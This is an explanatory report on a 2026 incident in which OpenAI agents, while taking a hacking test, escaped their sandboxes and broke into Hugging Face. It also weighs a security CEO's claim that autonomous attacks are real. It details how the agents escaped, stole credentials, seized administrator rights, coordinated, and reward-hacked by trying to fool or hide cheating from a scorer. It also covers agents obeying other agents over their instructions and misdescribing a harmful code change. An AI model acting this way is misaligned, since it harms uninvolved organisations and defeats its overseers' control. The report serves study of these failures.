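# The OpenAI–Hugging Face Break-in and the Huntress CEO's Claim That Autonomous Attacks Are Real

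## The interview and the incident it was about

CRN's *Huntress CEO*, an article of 10 August 2026, reported on an interview with Kyle Hanslovan, the chief executive of the security company Huntress. He said that autonomous hacking, meaning break-ins in which an AI system, not a person, works out each step, was "very much not theory anymore". He was talking about an incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had made public on 21 July, in which AI models it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hanslovan also discussed what this meant for the people who defend ordinary businesses, telling them that "we've all been drafted".

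### Hanslovan, Huntress and their audience

Hanslovan learned security from the attacker's side. According to Huntress, he enlisted in the US Air Force at 17, spent a decade supporting offensive cyber operations for the Air Force and the intelligence agencies, and then worked as a contractor in support of the National Security Agency. Black Hat's speaker biography, *Kyle Hanslovan*, adds service in the Maryland Air National Guard and a win in the hacking contest at the DEF CON 20 conference. That background makes him a good judge of whether a break-in took skill, but he is less qualified by it to judge how AI models behave under test or who will have the next models.

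He founded Huntress in 2015 with John Ferrell and Chris Bisnett. Its main product is managed endpoint detection and response, in which software on a customer's computers checks for signs of an intruder and Huntress's analysts investigate and act on what it finds. The company says it has more than 285,000 business customers. Most are small. In spring 2026, Hanslovan said on the podcast Inside the Network that the average contract was about $20,000 a year, and that he had found a "one to many" route to businesses with fewer than 250 employees through partner companies.

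Many of those partners are managed service providers (MSPs), companies that run IT, and often security, for many smaller organisations. A law firm or dental practice with twenty staff seldom employs anyone to look after its computers. It pays an MSP a regular fee to set up the machines, install updates, manage accounts, choose security products and respond when something breaks. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Huntress, describes hospitals, schools and shops as typical of the organisations that depend on MSPs.

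MSPs are also a large part of CRN's readership. CRN is a trade publication for "the channel", the industry's name for the companies between technology makers and their customers. Senior editor Kyle Alspach hosts its video series and podcast, *Security or Else!*, which comes out twice a month and promises to sort hype from reality. In *Why The Cybersecurity Channel Is Essential As An AI Reality Check*, Alspach (2026) conceded that the security industry has always had plenty of fear-based marketing and that AI had lately greatly increased it. The series' guests come largely from companies that sell security, including Hanslovan's.

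### The break-in and the terms it needs

OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each ask a model to exploit a known software flaw. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. Some of the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an unreleased internal research model, which the company calls IM1, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

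The models were working as agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a goal, picks an action such as running a command, reads the result and picks the next action, so it can take many steps without a person prompting each one. Hugging Face reported thousands of actions when it first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

An attack is autonomous if software chooses the steps, regardless of who chose the target and the goal. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set the goal of solving the ExploitGym tasks, and the agents arrived at the target themselves. If a criminal named a target and left the rest to an agent, that attack would also be autonomous, even though a person had chosen both the target and the goal. Much of the disagreement about what happened in July comes from people using "autonomous" for both cases.

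OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to sandboxes, isolated computing environments that are supposed to keep whatever runs inside them from reaching other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud, and the ones for ExploitGym had no direct internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. No patch exists yet for such a flaw, so installing updates promptly doesn't protect against it.

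The agents got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and additional zero-days. A credential is a password, token or key that lets its holder into a system. An intruder with a working credential doesn't need to exploit a flaw for that step, and the login may look like any other. This matters for small organisations, which can do little about zero-days but a good deal to protect their credentials.

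Open-weight models affect who could repeat the attack, because anyone can download their files and run them on their own machines. Their makers can't withdraw them afterwards or watch what people do with them. By contrast, only OpenAI ever had the internal research model, and after the break-in the company deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. But OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities.

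### What Hanslovan could know when he spoke

CRN did not date the recording, but Hanslovan discussed OpenAI's disclosure, so he spoke on or after 21 July. CRN noted that several more incidents came to light in the days after the recording, some involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and others involving OpenAI's models.

Two disclosures from that period fit the description. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its own trials of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting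 real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. If CRN meant these incidents, Hanslovan probably spoke in the last ten days of July.

Few details were public at that point. OpenAI (2026) had called its findings of 21 July preliminary. It had named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, outlined the escape and the break-in, and said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, summarised the news for CRN the next day but added little about the attack itself beyond Hugging Face's earlier notice and a comment from its chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "mind-blowing" that all of it had happened autonomously. By 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported, AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists'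 questions, saying that the investigation was still going on.

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven points to its statement. Fortune (2026) said the Hugging Face report read like science fiction. Hanslovan may have seen the report, or he may have spoken a few days before it came out.

Hanslovan did not have the full technical report, which OpenAI published on 26 August, sixteen days after his interview appeared. In that report, OpenAI first publicly disclosed that agents which should have worked separately had been exchanging messages and dividing up the work, and that related behaviour had begun in training runs in May. Hanslovan was therefore generalising from the company's first account of its own accident. The August report can support claims for which he had little evidence, as well as weaken some that looked safe in July.

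### Four claims

CRN quoted only a few of Hanslovan's sentences and paraphrased the rest. The claims in the quotes and the paraphrases aren't always equally strong, so they are worth comparing.

| Claim | Hanslovan's words | CRN's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous hacking is no longer theory | "this is real" | The threats that experts warned about are moving from hypotheticals into reality |
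| Security teams working at human speed cannot keep up | "There's no way a human's going to keep up with it" | Teams that rely on manual investigation or disconnected products will soon be overwhelmed |
| MSPs become more important | None | MSPs' expertise, and their view across many customers, become more critical |
| Everyone is involved, willing or not | "we've all been drafted—whether we like it or not" | This is a fight against AI-powered hacking |

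Read narrowly, the claim that autonomous attacks are no longer theoretical needs only one real case, and OpenAI had just supplied one. Hanslovan was not the first or only person to say so. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the incident implied that capabilities it called theoretical do apply in real-world settings. Three days later, Accenture executive Harpreet Sidhu told CRN much the same in *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are 'No Longer Theoretical'* (Alspach, 2026).

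CRN headlined the Hanslovan interview "The Autonomous Adversary Is Here", which goes further than the remarks it quotes from him. None of them contains the word "adversary", which implies an attacker that picks victims and wants something from them. Delangue saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. The Anthropic and UK cases also came out of security testing. These cases are good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems, but much weaker evidence that criminals have such agents. That depends on which models criminals can get and what it takes to run them.

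Hanslovan made two claims about speed, one stronger than the other. The milder one concerns teams that "can't leverage AI-native workflows", meaning roughly those that have not handed much of the routine work of detection and response to AI. The stronger one rules out human defenders altogether. His writing from around the same time supports the milder claim. In Huntress' *What comes next*, a post from about late July, he expected attackers to move "at machine speed" but wanted "humans in the lead", with analysts setting the direction and AI making them faster. He also warned that AI "can lie to you with a straight face", and described security products whose polished reports had misrepresented a normal login as an advanced campaign.

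The figures he gave on Inside the Network are consistent with this. He said that before 2022 Huntress already needed only one person for every 140,000 endpoints (customers' computers). But for a long time the company didn't use AI to write detection rules, because a model that reaches the same verdict 70% of the time leaves the other 30% of customers "really angry". By the spring of 2026 he thought some of the company's detectors were close to running without a person. He seems to think that people without heavy automation will lose, which is a much weaker claim than saying that people have no place in defence.

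Even the milder version has opponents, some of them on the same programme. In the first episode, CRN's *ThreatLocker CEO* reports, Danny Jenkins called fighting AI with AI "complete garbage". He argued that AI can't tell malicious intent from legitimate behaviour, since backup software and data-stealing software do the same things. He would rather block everything a customer has not approved in advance, which is the kind of control his company is known for. If he is right, a defender's reaction time matters less, because many attacks would fail before anyone had to react. In CRN's *The AI Vs. Humans Debate Is The Wrong Question In Cybersecurity*, Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security took a position in between, saying that defenders need the attackers' tools but people should stay involved in the most important decisions. The Hugging Face break-in can mainly show how fast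 the agents moved and how long the defenders took to notice and stop them, not which product a small firm should buy.

The claim about MSPs is available only in paraphrase, but Hanslovan's post contains an argument that would support it. A company that monitors many customers can detect an attack on some of them and protect the others before it reaches them. His example was a campaign that hits 300 companies at once, after which Huntress would "inoculate" millions of other organisations. An MSP also monitors many customers, though fewer than Huntress does. The argument works best when attackers reuse their methods. An agent that finds a new route into each victim might leave fewer signs in common, and then monitoring many customers would help less than Hanslovan supposes, though the MSP's hands-on knowledge of each customer would still help. Hanslovan also has a commercial interest in the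 claim, since MSPs sell his product.

The line about being drafted is the hardest to test because it isn't clear who "we" are. A month after the interview, Alspach retold it as a statement about MSPs, who had "all been drafted" into the response to autonomous attacks. That version is close to a truism, because customers who hear about such attacks will ask their MSP what it is doing about them. The sentence CRN first printed has no such limit and could include any organisation with a computer on the internet.

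The break-in gives the broad reading some support. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in becoming a target. The same was true of the owners of four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI's models also got into during the incident using exposed credentials. But the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold something they could use. A dental practice has no answers to ExploitGym, but it does have patient records and a bank account that interest criminals, so whether it has been drafted depends mainly on whether criminals can run agents like these.

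## Establishing what OpenAI's agents did

Three investigations cover the July break-in. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August draws on its own logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them the data but did not pay them.

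The scope they agreed with OpenAI did not cover how far the agents had compromised anyone's systems, so the damage figures come from the two companies. The companies' evidence matches on one important point. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its systems.

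### The test

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to work out which safeguards the model will need. To pass a task, an agent must exploit the flaw it is given and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

Each agent started with a sandbox, ordinary programming tools and access to an internal service that supplied software packages to many sandboxes at once. According to Wijk and colleagues, its instructions made clear that it should use only the intended flaw. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

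### May to 4 July

The first signs of trouble came during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI traced one to 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried to break into the package service to get them and failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a request for it where other agents could find it. The next day, an agent in the same training experiment, which did have limited internet access, searched Hugging Face for the file using a credential that one of the site's users had accidentally exposed.

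By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from training runs where OpenAI had not allowed internet access. Others, also in training, found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to create a repository, a shared store of files, on the site, and then set up a small application there. This happened in unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it with the July break-in. But the internal research model, which later did most of the damage, was in training during the same period, so it had learned in an environment where agents could do these things.

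On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. They kept those rights for more than a week and ran their own commands on the service. Their traffic overloaded it, and it went down late on 4 July. Engineers repairing it found an account and other changes that the agents had made. The engineers took the service offline, closed the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and brought up a fresh copy on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the messages the agents had left for one another.

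OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July before it understood how much the agents had been working together. The new agents had fewer resources than the earlier ones because the old accounts, messages and shared credentials were gone.

### 7 to 10 July

The first runs in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI dates the agents' first successful contact with an outside website to about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The agents gained outside access by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared package service. They also used that service to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others.

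On 9 July, OpenAI's agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, an agent found credentials for Hugging Face user accounts in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where anyone could see them. OpenAI counts 14, all with permission to add or change files. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials at this stage.

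Much of what the agents tried for the rest of that day was fairly ordinary. Some attempted to open Hugging Face accounts. Others asked the owners of private datasets for access, and a few owners agreed. By the evening the agents had internet access, an outside base and other people's logins, but had not yet got into Hugging Face's production systems.

### 11 to 13 July

That changed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent obtained internal credentials from one of Hugging Face's production servers. Other agents repeated the attack within hours. At 16:07 UTC an agent ran its own commands on a production server for the first time. Shortly before midnight, agents had full control of at least one server, and around midnight they gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of servers managed as one). OpenAI calculates that they went from running code on a single server to high-level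 access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, because so many ended together and none had discussed running out of budget at that point. Activity fell, but the attack continued without its coordinators. Later that day the remaining agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym, and joined Hugging Face's internal network. Early on 13 July they copied source code.

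The agents also altered one private code repository on 13 July and submitted a draft change to Hugging Face's software. Nobody merged or released the change, and it never reached the live service. Hugging Face locked the agents out that day.

The agents obtained some of the material they had searched for to help them pass the test, but it did not raise their scores. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the correct flags, and that its grading system did not run the additional check they were trying to pass.

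### 13 to 19 July

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI. From 9 July, some tried to replace a trusted component of the tests with their own version. They planted it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights over the rebuilt package service, a week after OpenAI brought it back.

Those rights outlasted the agents that won them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. By the end of that day agents had:

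- full control of one of the machines underneath the package service;
- administrator access to a research cluster;
- 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's central store, including some for its security monitoring tool.

They also created connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the public internet.

An alert that day led staff to start shutting down the tests at 17:37 UTC, three minutes after agents in one run had solved a hacking challenge as its designers intended. OpenAI then began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and its database and storage.

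In its account, OpenAI treats these attacks on its own systems as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and the distinction matters for judging Hanslovan's claim. The agents attacked OpenAI from inside its network, on machines it had given them, an advantage few attackers have. But they started outside Hugging Face's network and had to find exposed logins and flaws for themselves, which is much closer to a criminal's position.

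### What Hugging Face lost

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and copied four private code repositories. They also took other data that OpenAI describes as limited, including selected rows from private datasets and some private archives.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. Hugging Face also said the only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

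Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of "five datasets" covers only customer content, not the whole loss. It leaves out an internal database, the source code and the credentials.

The credentials were arguably the most serious part. OpenAI lists keys to Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code store, internal network and messaging platform, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. (The 14 user credentials of 10 July are separate, because the agents found them in public before they got in.) The agents used at least some of this access. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public evidence, found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

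OpenAI says its agents also put portions of the private data in public Hugging Face repositories, in some cases encrypted. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. The company also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. An altered model or package could have spread the attack to everyone who downloaded it. The later summary reported the same finding, apart from the five datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked.

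The harm was small for such a deep intrusion, probably largely because of what the agents were looking for. They had keys to databases and cloud accounts, but they were after clues to a test and had no use for ransom money or customer records. The modest losses are therefore a poor guide to what a criminal would have done with the same access.

### The other organisations affected

The Modal customer was the most seriously affected party after Hugging Face and OpenAI. On 9 July, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found the customer's application, which was running CyberGym. The agent broke in to look for answers that an earlier test run might have left there. OpenAI found that the agent got nothing useful, but the agents kept the application as a base and ran much of the attack on Hugging Face through it.

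Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left part of the application open, so anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes. He added that Modal's own platform was not compromised (both comments reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agrees on both points, although its agents still had to exploit the application to take full control of the customer's part of Modal's cloud.

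This is the closest the incident came to an attack on an ordinary small organisation. The customer did not have the answers, but its internet-connected computer was enough to make it useful for another four days. This complicates the idea that small organisations are safe if they hold nothing an attacker wants.

A second bystander was a user of a file storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Agents found the user's credentials in a public archive on 9 July and kept stolen credentials and other material in the account until 13 July. OpenAI has no evidence that the agents affected the service beyond that account.

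OpenAI counted four outside accounts in its July statement. The agents used one to relay traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The first two accounts seem to be those of the Modal customer and the user of Organization 1, though OpenAI has not explicitly said so. The statement also mentions a few more accounts that models had entered during other tests.

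### Figures that seem to conflict

Hugging Face's first notice attributed the attack to a single "autonomous AI agent system", and its later summary still referred to "the agent". On 27 August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that hundreds of agents had taken part. Both accounts described the same attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed it largely from logs on the Modal customer's application. Many agents worked through that one application, so they probably looked like one attacker in its logs. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts and could tell the agents apart.

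They counted each run of a model on its own task as one agent. By that measure, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were running the internal research model and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is also correct to say two models were responsible.

The figure of 700 agents is an estimate. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it, and they warn that it made mistakes. To check whether they had missed agents, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders. They concluded that the agents in their dataset sent well over 95% of the relevant messages, which makes a large undercount of agents unlikely. Many of the transcripts have gaps, so they capture only a little over 90% of that activity.

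The number of actions is simpler. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July gave "more than 17,000 recorded events", and its later work refined this to about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, puts the exact total at 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day:

| Date | Recovered actions |
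|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

More than a quarter of the actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the 17,613 actions failed, as Fortune noted from the company's account. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. It averages about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which seems very few for software that could run for days, so the agents probably did much more that those logs don't show. The total indicates how persistently the agents tried, but it is a poor measure of their total activity or the damage.

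Hugging Face's recovered record of the campaign covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That includes the time the agents spent establishing themselves on the Modal customer's application and looking for logins. They were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's time of 04:38 UTC on 11 July for the first internal credentials. Hugging Face therefore had about two and a half days to notice an intruder. The equivalent period for OpenAI was almost ten weeks, from the first request one agent left for others on 12 May to the shutdown on 19 July.

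## Judging how far the agents acted on their own

An attack is autonomous if software chooses its steps, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. People may still set the goal, pick the victim, know that the attack is happening or have the power to stop it. OpenAI's staff set the original goal and the conditions, and they could have stopped the runs. The agents chose Hugging Face and worked out how to get in. Nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, although some staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

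### How investigators studied the agents' reasoning

Much of the evidence on who decided what comes from text the agents wrote. Models like these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, analysing these records. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

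On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later calculated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity and invited the investigators back to study a far more complete set.

OpenAI also limited the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

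OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It removed some details of how it trained and used the internal research model, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators said the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

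A bigger problem is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately written an innocent-sounding description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They warned that its summaries might make the agents look better intentioned and better coordinated than they were.

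This mainly affects the count of 700 attackers and everything about motives and scruples, which depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The count of 1,200 agents in contact is less affected because it comes from a simple text search.

### What people decided

OpenAI's staff gave every agent a task from ExploitGym. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into an attack that runs code it should not be able to run, and return the flag as proof. The flaws come from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine used in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

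OpenAI asked its agents to hack, but each was supposed to attack one program through one flaw. The test's designers expected some agents to find other ways in. An agent succeeded only if it returned the right flag and another AI model, after reading its transcript, confirmed that it had used the intended flaw.

In the designers' trials, GPT-5.5 returned 210 correct flags but passed the second check on only 120 tasks. Agents that took another route had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, they decided the given flaw was useless and looked for a new one. Models were already working around obstacles this way two months before the break-in, though they were still attacking the programs they had been given.

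The safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. These are the company's own results and it has a stake in them, but they suggest that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on conditions people had chosen.

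The length of the runs was another human choice. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI offers its customers.

### What the agents decided

The agents' choice of steps matters most to Hanslovan's claim, since a criminal could supply the goal and the target. In July the agents also chose the target. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, one of them noticed a dataset on Hugging Face containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so the agent asked the others whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. Some started searching, and one found working credentials the next morning. Wijk and colleagues found no human instruction in this sequence.

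Most of the attackers joined only after an agent had shown on 11 July that it could extract internal data. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

The agents assigned work to one another. One agent with an unusually large budget had taken over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, mostly for research into cheating the test. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into specialised jobs.

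The attack was autonomous, but the agents did not act as a single mind following a plan. Their organisation often worked badly. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

### Why the agents went so far

The trouble began with tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

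Some of the 198 may be impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some of the flaws might not be exploitable and that they didn't have a solution for every task. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, even if the agent had obtained it without using the intended flaw.

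An agent with a solvable task could finish it and stop, but one with an impossible task ran out of legitimate things to try and began looking for other versions of the software or for published solutions. This search led it to the shared package service, one of the few things it could reach outside its sandbox, where it found the other agents' messages.

The agents' persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to keep working on hard problems, and its agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which suggests that its earlier training did too little to encourage this.

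The agents had also learned to cheat. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If a trick the task's designers did not intend scores as well as a real solution, the model learns to use the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking.

OpenAI found examples in its training records of agents being rewarded for breaking through technical barriers. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the site gave it no way to set the time. It gained administrator rights over the machine it was using, changed the time and was also rewarded. In both cases, training taught the model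 that getting past a barrier this way was a good way to finish a task.

To see whether such behaviour had become more common, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models produced during training. In one training run that contributed to the internal research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious kinds, such as passing data, rose sharply.

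OpenAI had adjusted its detection tools with hindsight to look for this behaviour. That may have raised the number of cases found, but it would not by itself explain why cases rose during the run, because the same tools covered the whole period. The evidence that training contributed to the July behaviour is therefore fairly good, though it comes only from OpenAI and does not show how much of the behaviour training caused.

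Finally, the agents adopted one another's goals. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks the models generalised from this to cooperating with any agent they met. They trusted other agents too readily. For example, one agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the test worked.

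OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The scale was certainly unusual, but models have cheated in other hacking tests too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model took a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules.

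The institute gave the rates in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums, because AISI used an AI model to find the cheating and the model may have missed some. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI concluded that a developer's training methods have a large influence, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

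The institute also described a smaller incident similar to the break-in. It had accidentally given a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The model had no other agents encouraging it, so an impossible task and a persistent model can be enough to start an attack on outside systems. The July attack probably grew so large because many agents were involved.

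### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Most of the agents already had their flags and were trying to pass the second check, which OpenAI was not running. Some had read about this check in the ExploitGym paper after reaching the internet, and had warned the others. The agents hoped Hugging Face's records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how to pass it.

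To test this explanation, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
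| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The two motives also overlap, because a transcript of someone else's attempt could show both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

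Even so, their account is better supported than OpenAI's first one. It explains why agents with correct flags kept attacking for days, and why many of them went after Hugging Face when they were already convinced their task had no solution. In August, OpenAI partly moved towards this account. It still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that the agents often reasoned about the scorer and that this kept many of them attacking. An attempt to steal answers better explains some of the earlier activity, such as the break-in at the Modal customer's application on 9 July.

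An agent that steals an answer is still pursuing the goal people gave it, but one that decides the assignment is impossible and sets out to deceive the scorer has replaced that goal with a new one. OpenAI's staff set the original goal, but by 11 July many of the agents were working towards goals that no person had given them.

### Agents that objected

The transcripts make it hard to believe that the agents misunderstood the rules. That still seemed possible in late July, when Fortune suggested that they might not have considered their actions cheating. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were unintended. They found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

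A few agents acted on such doubts. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI found others that called the attack unethical and left the group, and some that tried to stop the transfer of private data. Some agents set limits but kept taking part. One had a key that let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, but it kept using its stolen credentials. Another proposed to the group that it email a dataset's owner from a hacked account to ask for access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

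These were exceptions, as most agents that expressed doubts carried on. One justified this by noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Many also looked for ways to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, though the investigators found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

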